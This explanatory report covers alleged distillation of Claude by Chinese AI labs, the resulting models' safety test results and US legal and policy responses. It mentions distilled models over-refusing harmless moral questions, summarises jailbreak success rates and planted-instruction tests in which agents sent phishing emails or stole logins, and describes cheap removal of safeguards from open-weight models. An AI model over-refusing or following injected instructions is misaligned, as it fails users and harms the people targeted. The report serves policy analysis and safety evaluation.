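A developer can also try to distil refusals, with mixed results. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that student models trained this way became easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards. When trained only on simple refusals, two of three students became harder to jailbreak, by 1.7 and 6.7 percentage points, while the third became easier to jailbreak by 7 points.

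### How the companies' models performed in safety tests

In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's early reasoning model R1, and all 50 worked. Fortune (2025) quoted their report as saying that other leading models had shown at least partial resistance.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a broader comparison that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that R1-0528, an updated R1 and the most secure DeepSeek model in the test, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI also planted malicious instructions where AI agents would encounter them. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions,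 and some sent phishing emails or stole login details in the simulation.

DeepSeek's newer models refuse direct harmful requests more reliably but can still be jailbroken. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every direct request, but three different jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time. One of them had circulated on social media for use against an earlier DeepSeek model and worked on V4 Pro unchanged.

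For Moonshot, the best evidence concerns hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American institutes, found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attacking a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average and completed it once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, but the institutes had switched off those models' outer filters to measure their full ability, so the test does not compare Moonshot's safeguards with American ones.

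MiniMax did much better in a test of whether models would help terrorists. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, reported the test in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point. His team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, each to a single request with no follow-up. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, and MiniMax came close behind. With only about 90 responses per model, small differences in the ranking mean little, but a model that had lost its safeguards would probably not rank this high.

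### Does distillation cause weak safeguards?

The test results don't suggest that more distillation from Claude means weaker safeguards. DeepSeek had some of the poorest results, though Anthropic attributed only about 1% of the February exchanges to it, compared with about 79% to MiniMax. The comparison is rough, since the tests differed and nobody outside the companies knows which models learned from Claude. Sokhansanj wanted CAISI to study whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them.

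A cleaner comparison comes from six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested how well they recognised risky content. They averaged 74.0%, about two points below the models DeepSeek had started from. After the researchers gave them extra safety training, they averaged 83.1%, which suggests that a developer willing to do so could more than make up for the safety lost in distillation.

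DeepSeek seems not to have given these small models safety training. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found no record of any, although DeepSeek had trained R1 itself with a safety reward model built from 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. That training evidently did not protect R1 from jailbreaks, so how well a developer does safety training matters as well as whether it does any.

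*DART* (2026) describes a similar repair. A student model learned its teacher's reasoning about when to treat demographic groups differently, but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. The researchers audited the student's answers and retrained it, which made it more accurate and less toxic than the model they started with. Distillation also affects different kinds of safety differently. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models leaked private information in 50% of attempts under one attack, compared with 97% for ordinary chat models, but they also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, up from 0.5%.

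The safety of an open-weight model depends heavily on its developer. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss to reason about safety rules before answering. The American models in CAISI's 2025 test, including gpt-oss, complied with only 5 to 12% of jailbroken requests, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

The Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has done better on safeguards than DeepSeek or Moonshot. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's model refused most of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and it never refused CAISI's practical exploit-writing tasks. Anthropic later accused Zhipu of distilling Claude too, but the campaign it reported took place in June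 and July, and GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so at least part of the campaign came too late to contribute to that model.

Some of the gap in CAISI's comparisons comes from how the companies sell their models rather than how they train them. In the GLM-5.2 study, CAISI tested the American models with their outer filters on, as customers get them, but ran downloaded copies of the Chinese models without added filters.

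Anthropic was right that a distilled model is unlikely to retain the original model's safeguards, because distillation doesn't transfer most of them. But its suggestion that dangerous abilities spread with many protections "stripped out entirely" is overstated, because the distilled model's developer can build new ones. These companies have built some, with very uneven results.

### Military use of DeepSeek

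There is good public evidence that the Chinese military wants to use commercial AI, and nearly all of it concerns DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, examined military procurement notices. It reported that experts in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) hope to use DeepSeek throughout command, intelligence and reconnaissance. Over six months, dozens of notices were for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The study acknowledged that this is a small number for a site that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters found about a dozen such tenders in 2025, according to Taiwan News.

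Some of the notices closely match Anthropic's warnings about cyber operations and disinformation. In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes this notice and another in which the buyer requested a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. A notice shows what a unit wanted to buy, which may differ from what it received or used.

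On 28 January 2026, less than a month before Anthropic's post, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that DeepSeek was "now integrated" into PLA systems, including those of military hospitals and units that plan defence mobilisation. His letter also said that Chinese police were reportedly building DeepSeek into surveillance and predictive policing.

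Moolenaar's claims about military and police use relied on the Jamestown study and a Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief whose title refers to "Non-Combat Duties", so his letter adds little independent evidence on that point. Its new material came from Nvidia records that the committee had obtained, which showed that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800 chips. Moolenaar acknowledged that there was no public indication at the time that DeepSeek was a military supplier. He concluded that sellers cannot reliably tell civilian customers in China from military ones, and wanted the Commerce Department to enforce its H200 rule strictly, even if that ended the sales.

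Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, which it said would make no sense to run on American technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. The Chinese embassy objected to stretching the concept of national security. Sunny Cheung, who co-wrote the Jamestown study, had found that military contractors increasingly claimed to use only domestic hardware such as Huawei's. Reuters said in an article in The Jerusalem Post that it could not confirm this.

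Moonshot and MiniMax could also supply the Chinese military, even though they are privately owned. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services to the PLA. Nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership, and those suppliers won 764 contracts.

None of this evidence shows that the Chinese military gained an ability that came from Claude. The tenders specify DeepSeek's models, and nobody has shown that those versions were trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic's claim was about what laboratories can do with copied abilities, and the procurement record makes that plausible. Because DeepSeek releases its weights, a military unit can also download a model without the company's help.

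### Did the Chinese government direct the campaigns?

Anthropic told Fox News that it had no evidence of direct coordination by the Chinese government. Fox added that proxy services selling access to American models operate openly in China. That suggests officials tolerate these services, which is much less than ordering a distillation campaign.

Anthropic's argument does not depend on such an order, because an army can adopt a commercial model after its developer has finished it. Armies elsewhere do this too. Fox noted that the US military had reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Moolenaar and Anthropic see a greater danger in China because Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. That gives reason to expect that the state could obtain a company's models, but it does not show that the state planned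 the distillation.

DeepSeek's use of Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to political questions is the finding that most closely ties the campaigns to state policy. Anthropic plausibly inferred that DeepSeek wanted them to train its own models. But Chinese developers have to follow censorship rules anyway, so the prompts are as consistent with a company obeying the law as with one taking instructions from officials.

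The prompts reveal more about safeguards. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek used a stronger model to teach its own model what to avoid. It could have tried the same method to collect examples of how to handle requests about weapons.

How much Claude contributed to the censorship in DeepSeek's models is unknown. Anthropic did not say how many of DeepSeek's exchanges asked Claude for censored answers. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Later that year, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7% in English. Anthropic did not accuse Moonshot of asking Claude for censored answers, so a company can probably produce this behaviour without Claude's help.

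Moolenaar's letter also describes a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, such as Uyghurs or the Falun Gong religious movement. CrowdStrike could not determine why.

### What open release adds

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them. If researchers discover a new jailbreak, Anthropic can change Claude for all its customers or close the accounts of people who abuse it. DeepSeek can correct its next release, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it, as Struppek and colleagues pointed out.

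They can also remove a model's safeguards, however well the developer trained it. Other people had already removed the safety training from two models in Hadley's sample, and those models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. CTC Sentinel also cited a 2023 experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 to reduce the refusal rate of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to about 1%. Others have since removed refusals from Kimi K2, which is more than ten times as large. Removing safeguards can make a model less capable. Very large models also need expensive hardware, but a company in a permissive country could run one and sell access.

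Llama 2 is an American model, and Hadley thought people could probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model. An equally capable open-weight model trained without another company's outputs would pose the same danger. Distillation adds to the risk only if it makes the best open-weight models more capable or makes them available sooner.

How much sooner a given ability is openly released depends on how much Claude's answers help, which is unsettled. Tarun Chhabra estimated that distillation halved America's lead, which would make the release six to nine months earlier. If Helen Toner is right that distillation is not the main reason Chinese companies keep up, the effect is probably smaller.

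Claude's safeguards may also prevent distillers from copying some of its most dangerous abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* pointed out that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of hacking. In the exploit-writing test, K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious result, while the American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks.

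This is a reasonable explanation, though K3 may be weaker at very hard tasks. Blocking such answers doesn't prevent all the harm, because much hacking is ordinary programming, and the three companies collected plenty of programming answers. The British and American institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. Moonshot released K3's weights four days after the institutes published that finding.

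## What did Anthropic ask Congress to do, and what did the law already forbid?

In its February 2026 statement, Anthropic asked very little of policymakers. It called for "rapid, coordinated action" by AI companies, policymakers and the wider AI community, later adding cloud providers, but named no bill, agency or penalty. It argued that distillation strengthened the case for restricting China's access to chips, but did not ask Congress to tighten those restrictions or reverse the previous month's H200 rule.

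Anthropic accused the companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. It cited no law and made no request about AI services. Lichtenberg made the statement sound more demanding by reporting in *Fortune* that Anthropic wanted tighter controls on "AI services" as well as chips, and that it had accused the companies of violating "corporate law".

### The June letter and the Alibaba allegation

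In June Anthropic made a larger accusation and added specific requests. It wrote on 10 June to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls and sanctions. It also put its case to White House officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, which drew on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

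Freifeld reported that Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the total was more than one and a half times the February figure for all three companies. The operators concentrated on software engineering and on the reasoning that agents need. Neither Freifeld nor The Next Web described how Anthropic had tied the accounts to Alibaba.

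Anthropic presented the campaign as defiance, because Michael Kratsios of the White House had publicly condemned such campaigns in an April memo. IAPS dated the memo to 23 April, one day after the campaign began, so nearly all of the campaign took place after the memo.

The June figure greatly understated Alibaba's activity. In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba. More than 120 million of those either took place after 5 June or had gone undetected when Anthropic wrote to the senators.

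The Defense Department had put Alibaba on a list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, which Anthropic mentioned in the letter. Alibaba denied any military affiliation and sued the department to get off the list.

Anthropic told the senators that distillation turned American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors", as Retail Gazette quoted it. It wanted the government to:

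- share intelligence about distillation with AI companies;
- clarify the antitrust rules, so that the companies can share more with one another;
- strengthen the export controls on chips;
- close the route through overseas data centres;
- penalise companies that extract answers on a large scale.

### Sharing information

Anthropic can see accounts, payments and prompts, but a proxy service may hide who is behind them. Intelligence agencies may know who owns a shell company or which laboratory employs someone. Anthropic and the agencies could combine this information to identify who ran a campaign more reliably than Anthropic can alone.

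Toner told the Senate that some small voluntary programmes at the National Security Agency and CAISI already do this, and recommended expanding them. She also wanted the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their distillation and whether the Chinese government helps them. Anthropic has no power to search for the internal messages that might answer these questions.

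Sharing intelligence was the least controversial of Anthropic's requests. The White House had promised to do so in its April memo, and Anthropic said in the letter that it supported those efforts. The main drawback is that detecting distillation could divert resources from other work, and Toner warned against taking them from efforts to detect Chinese use of AI in cyberattacks. Sharing also carries a risk for unrelated customers of proxy services, which mix their requests with those of distillers.

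Sharing information between companies is legally harder, because antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on whom they will serve. Suppose Anthropic sends OpenAI a suspected distiller's payment details and both companies ban the customer. They may only be protecting themselves, but they are also two leading suppliers cutting off a company that wants to compete with them.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. AI companies already rely on the act to share some information about distillation, but Toner had heard in private conversations that their lawyers advise them to limit what they share. The lawyers may be cautious partly because a customer who pays for answers and then misuses them is not obviously a cyber threat. When Sokhansanj wrote in July, Congress had extended the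 exemption only to 30 September 2026.

Toner recommended that the Justice Department issue guidance confirming that AI companies may coordinate their defences. Anthropic directed its request to the administration, which can issue guidance without Congress. Guidance would indicate what the department is unlikely to prosecute, but it would not bind a court or stop a private company from suing. Sokhansanj therefore suggested legislation creating a narrow exemption as an alternative.

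A broad exemption could let the largest developers agree on what counts as illicit distillation and use a shared blacklist against an American start-up as easily as against Alibaba. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting only the exchange of technical indicators and leaving each company to decide for itself whether to close an account.

### Chips and overseas data centres

Stronger chip controls would not have forbidden what Alibaba allegedly did. Kevin Wolf, who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model". The controls could only limit what Alibaba does with Claude's answers afterwards. In February Anthropic presented the controls as a way to limit the scale of distillation. In June Sarah Heck presented them as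 a punishment for distillation. The June argument is easier to defend because a punishment can work even if distillation needs hardly any chips.

The request about data centres concerns the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the export controls do not cover. Some have physically carried training data to clusters in South-East Asia, according to Just Security. The Biden administration wrote a framework to restrict China's access to AI computing in the cloud, but President Trump rescinded it a few days before it was due to take effect.

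One way to close the gap is to require a licence for remote use, as the rules already do for shipment. Just Security's article proposed a narrower measure that would forbid American cloud companies from renting AI training capacity to named Chinese laboratories. Under either rule, cloud companies would lose some business, possibly to foreign competitors. The cloud companies would also have to find out who is really behind each customer, which Anthropic has struggled to do with its own accounts.

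Renting chips and querying Claude are different activities, though politicians sometimes treat them as one problem. Representative Michael Lawler told *Fortune* that his Remote Access Security Act was meant to prevent things like the Alibaba campaign. A rule on rented chips would limit where Alibaba can train a model, but it would not stop a reseller from passing Alibaba's prompts to Claude unless Congress also treated the use of a model as an export.

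Direct controls on access to models soon hurt Anthropic itself. On 12 June, two days after the date on Anthropic's letter, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on security grounds. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. The Next Web described the letter as an attempt to keep that dispute separate from distillation, but the letter was dated before the order.

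### Penalties

A laboratory loses little when Anthropic bans accounts that a reseller can replace. A penalty would deter the laboratory only if it threatened access to something harder to replace, such as American chips, banks or investors.

The Entity List is the quickest way to do that. To list a company, the Commerce Department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. Just Security's article recommended starting there with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If they continued, the government would then sanction the people who ran the campaigns and the resellers who helped them, and finally the laboratories. At each stage, the government would tell the companies what they had to do to have the penalties lifted.

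The low standard of proof makes the Entity List fast, but it also means a company could lose its suppliers based largely on a competitor's account. Some listed Chinese companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earth minerals, which the United States lacks the capacity to process. Sokhansanj thought sanctions might work better as a punishment or a foreign policy tool than as a way to stop distillation.

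Any penalty also needs a definition that separates Alibaba's alleged conduct from ordinary practice. Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models. *The Daily Dish*, published by the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, warned that broad restrictions could slow innovation and hurt American developers. A penalty for using false identities and repeatedly evading bans would avoid most of this problem because it would not apply to developers who distil openly.

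OpenAI's February memo to the House focused on defence. Just Security objected that two of its proposals, intelligence sharing and best practices for resisting distillation, would not deter anyone. Anthropic's first two requests in June were similar to OpenAI's, but it also called for penalties, which were meant to give the laboratories more to lose.

### Breach of contract

Anthropic's complaint that the companies violated its terms of service is a contract claim. Whether they also broke any other law is unsettled. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets lawyer, told *The New York Times* in June that it was "not clear" whether distillation is illegal, according to a notice from her law firm, Beck Reed Riden, titled *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

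The most thorough study of such terms is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor. They noted that people must accept Anthropic's terms to create a Claude account, and that American courts generally enforce agreements made this way. Yet they found no AI developer that had sued for damages or a court order to enforce its terms, only developers that had suspended accounts.

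Proxy services make a contract claim much harder, because a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a reseller opens the accounts, perhaps under a false name, and sells Claude's answers to MiniMax, Anthropic has a contract with the reseller but not with MiniMax. The claim is stronger if a laboratory's own staff opened the accounts. Even then, Anthropic would have to quantify its loss, though the distillers paid for many of the answers.

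Courts may also refuse to enforce a ban on using a model's answers to build a competing model, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In a 2024 case, Judge William Alsup applied that principle against the social network X when it tried to stop a company from copying public posts. Not all courts take this view, but Henderson and Lemley considered bans on competition the least likely of all AI terms of use to survive.

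But a company is usually free to choose its customers, so Anthropic's complaint that companies it had barred gained access by deception is stronger than its complaint that they trained models on what they bought.

### Copyright

Copyright gives Anthropic almost no protection against distillation. Under American law, a work generally needs a human author to be copyrighted, so Anthropic usually does not own the text Claude writes. Copyright might protect parts of Claude itself, such as its software, but those parts stay on Anthropic's servers, and distillers never copy them.

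Courts have also allowed companies to study a competitor's product in order to reproduce what it does. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compared distillation with two such cases, both about reverse engineering video game systems. The comparison assumes lawful access, so it is weaker where the distiller used a false account, although using one cannot give the model's developer a copyright it did not already have.

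Congress could create a right that would let AI companies control what others do with text that no person at those companies wrote. Sokhansanj opposed this, as did Henderson and Lemley.

### Computer fraud

False accounts matter most under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Until 2021, some courts applied it to anyone who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court ended that in *Van Buren v. United States*, ruling that a police officer did not violate the act when he searched, for an improper purpose, a database he was entitled to use. By the same reasoning, a customer with a legitimate account does not violate the act by training a model on Claude's answers.

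The law is more likely to apply if the distiller was never entitled to use the account. Sokhansanj pointed to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions for entering other people's credentials on a public website to reach protected records. Using stolen API keys, which Anthropic reported in September, is similar. Sokhansanj thought that returning under a new name after a ban could also break the law. Opening a first account under an invented name is a harder case, because the lie may break only a rule in Anthropic's terms without bypassing a technical barrier.

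The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said campaigns with thousands of fraudulent accounts probably violated the act, but noted that the United States often cannot enforce criminal charges against people in China. The act also allows civil lawsuits, and Alibaba would be easier to reach that way than a private Chinese start-up because its shares trade in New York and it was already litigating against the Pentagon in American courts.

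### Trade secrets and economic espionage

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, Anthropic would have to show that Claude's answers contained such a secret and that the distillers used improper means to get it.

The deception helps show improper means. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, an article in the legal newsletter legallayer, argued that the act already covers fake accounts and routers that hide where a request came from. The act permits reverse engineering, but in the article's view this protects people who own a product outright, not customers who accepted conditions and broke them. Henderson and Lemley doubted that a company could use standard terms to take away the right to reverse engineer.

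Anthropic would find it harder to show that Claude's answers are secret, since it sells them to anyone with an account. Its best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over life insurance quotes that anyone could look up one at a time, because the defendant had collected so many of them. But those quotes came from an existing database. Claude composes each answer on request, so there is no comparable collection to take.

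Anthropic has a better claim over Claude's hidden reasoning, because that reasoning is valuable and Anthropic tries to keep it from customers. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the legal position would be different if distillers could obtain the full private reasoning, but that there was no evidence they had. Anthropic's September report weakened the point about evidence by describing a laboratory that had found ways to extract that reasoning. Toner suggested another possible claim, that a distiller who recreates a competitor's training data might be improperly acquiring a trade secret.

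The Economic Espionage Act makes stealing trade secrets a crime, so prosecutors would face the same problem of secrecy. For the act's most serious offence, they would also have to prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in what Toner called the first AI-related conviction under the act. Ding had copied confidential files from inside the company, many of them about its AI chips, whereas distillers have no access to such files.

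Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that Congress should criminalise intentional distillation that violates terms of service. In his testimony, *Protecting Our Edge*, he explained that claims beyond breach of contract were difficult under existing law. His proposal would solve that problem, but it would also let companies decide what is criminal by rewriting their terms. Sokhansanj preferred to punish the deception, since treating every violation of a company's terms as theft has no obvious limit.

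### Is it fair for Anthropic to complain?

Anthropic trained Claude on other people's work, often without asking them. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors who had accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries. Reddit had also accused it of taking users' posts without permission. After the February statement, Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", and many people online made the same point.

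The settlement was more about piracy than training. Judge Alsup, who also heard the authors' case, had ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission from the copyright owner, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not fair use. That ruling makes Anthropic's position more awkward in one respect. If a company may learn from an author's books without permission, it is hard to see why another should need permission to learn from Claude's answers, which have no human author. Henderson and Lemley saw "a certain hypocrisy" in claiming fair use for one's own training while forbidding competitors to do the same.

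They also suggested that this conflict helps explain why AI companies have not sued to enforce their own terms. AI companies collect text from websites whose terms often forbid it. If Anthropic persuaded a court to enforce such terms against a company that trains on the text, website owners could cite the decision against Anthropic.

Just Security's article argued that the two kinds of conduct are not equivalent, because the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past restrictions. This distinguishes them from a company that reads public websites, but less clearly from one that downloads pirated books. The article's stronger point is about accountability, since authors could sue Anthropic in an American court and got paid, whereas no Chinese laboratory has been held accountable for distillation in the same way.

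The article's main argument was that if copied abilities could strengthen the Chinese military, the government has its own reason to stop the copying, even when the victim has behaved badly. That is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy over Anthropic's requests for intelligence sharing and chip controls. It would not justify new ownership rights over models' answers, because those would also bind people who pose no military threat.

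## Which measures did Congress and the administration take?

By early December 2026, there was no sign that Congress had enacted a law against distillation or that the administration had penalised a Chinese company for it. A House committee had approved one bill on the subject, the White House had issued a memo, and three security agencies had published an advisory. In June, the Commerce Department issued an order using export controls to restrict access to Claude, but it directed the order at Anthropic.

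### The House Select Committee's April report

On 16 April, seven weeks after the February statement, John Moolenaar's committee published its report on how China obtains American AI technology, which it summarised on its website in the House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). Most of the report is about chips and the machines that make them. One of its eight findings concerns distillation, which the committee wanted Congress to treat as industrial espionage. The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended that Congress:

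- direct the State Department to assess whether distillation by state-affiliated firms threatens national security, and to refer suitable cases to the Justice Department;
- define adversarial distillation as a category of controlled technology transfer;
- direct the Bureau of Industry and Security to consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List, with a presumption that it would refuse licences;
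- fund a centre at the Department of Homeland Security where AI companies could share information about threats.

These proposals are not binding. The new definition could change the law most. American export law covers technical know-how as well as goods, so passing it to a foreign company can require a licence. If Congress treated distillation as a transfer of know-how, a reseller that supplied MiniMax with Claude's answers might break export law as well as Anthropic's terms. That would answer Kevin Wolf's objection that querying a model is not exporting it.

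Anthropic's influence is clearest in the Entity List proposal. The committee cited the February statement, and in its account of American companies' disclosures, only Anthropic named Moonshot and MiniMax. The idea for the information-sharing centre came earlier, from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

The committee also did its own research on proxy services. It found two free programs for rerouting requests to AI models, One API and New API, which people had copied and modified about 11,000 times. One reseller, CloseAI, counted Alibaba, Tencent and Tsinghua University among its customers and advertised "model distillation training" as a use for its service. Another, Chatfire, supplied more than 70 smaller resellers and handled over $1 million worth of requests a day. These findings support Anthropic's claim that a large market in disguised access exists, but they do not show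 that DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax bought anything there.

The committee also concluded that the Chinese state can obtain every prompt and answer that passes through these services, because their traffic runs over the networks of two state-owned companies, China Telecom and China Unicom. That overstates what a network operator can normally see, because most internet traffic is encrypted. The operator can tell who is connecting to whom but cannot read the text. The reseller can read it, though, and Chinese law can compel the reseller to cooperate too.

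Zhipu's record suggests that the Entity List would do little to stop distillation directly. The committee pointed to Zhipu, which the bureau listed in January 2025, as the model for how to treat DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic later accused Zhipu of distilling Claude in June and July 2026. Listing restricts what suppliers may send a company, but Zhipu could still buy Claude's answers from a reseller. Chinese companies can lawfully buy chips just below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's L20, and can apply for H200s. If the three companies were listed, they would probably get neither.

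### How the model theft bill would work

The main bill on distillation is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April with Moolenaar as a cosponsor. The bill calls illicit distillation a "model extraction attack" and defines it almost exactly as the committee did in its report a day later. The term covers unauthorised querying of a closed American model in order to build or improve another model, if the person doing it meets any one of three conditions:

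- getting round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- breaking terms of service that forbid training another model on the answers.

Under the bill, investigators could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing, their concentration on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used similar evidence in February, including its comparison of MiniMax's traffic with the company's product plans. The bill names no AI company, so this resemblance is only circumstantial evidence that Anthropic influenced the drafting. Bloomberg described the bill as Congress's first major step to address the concerns of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*.

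If the bill became law, the government would have 180 days to identify the foreign organisations responsible for such attacks, the resellers that knowingly gave them access, and any government bodies that helped. Within 210 days it would have to report to Congress, publish advice for AI companies and vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List. It would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" online, and the Commerce Department would set up a confidential channel for AI companies to report attacks. The president could freeze offenders' US assets under existing emergency powers.

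These measures do not guarantee a penalty. The officials who decide on the Entity List would have to vote on a listing but could reject it, and the bill would allow the president to freeze assets but not require it. The administration can already impose both penalties under existing law. The bill would add a requirement to investigate and publish names.

Under a literal reading, the compulsory vote covers only attacks that happen after the government completes its assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, only attacks in the 30 days before the vote was due would count. The vote would not cover the campaigns that Anthropic described in February, though the president could still freeze the companies' assets over them.

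Another problem is the definition's breadth. Suppose a student in Toronto opens a Claude account in her own name, collects 5,000 answers and trains a small rival chatbot on them. She meets the third condition without deceiving anyone, because she has broken Anthropic's terms. Canada is not one of the bill's countries of concern, but she would still be an "entity of concern" because the bill applies that term to any foreign person who carries out an attack. xAI would not be one because it is American, even though Elon Musk acknowledged that it had distilled OpenAI's models.

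*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, quotes critics who objected to this reliance on terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. They wanted a definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, which would exclude the student but still cover MiniMax's alleged conduct. They also thought the government could put a company on the public list based on an American competitor's claims, and wanted it to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. That seems a reasonable requirement for a public blacklist, especially since Anthropic has published so little of its evidence. But the bill bars the government from disclosing an AI company's confidential information on the list without permission.

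FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the bill in June with an argument close to Anthropic's. It said the bill would close a loophole that lets China get around the chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. The group was wrong to contrast distillation with training, because a distiller still has to train a model. The bill contains no new restrictions on chips.

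### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 on 22 April, a week after Huizenga introduced it, as part of a package of export control bills. 何 reported that nobody on the committee objected. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026) gives the 22 April date.

In June, Huizenga tried to get H.R. 8283 passed faster by attaching it to what appears to be the House's version of the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes a defence authorization act almost every year, so members often attach other bills to it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 16 June, would have added the whole of H.R. 8283 with nearly the same text. The main change was that the Commerce Department, which also administers the Entity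 List, would have replaced the State Department as the lead agency for the assessment and the public list.

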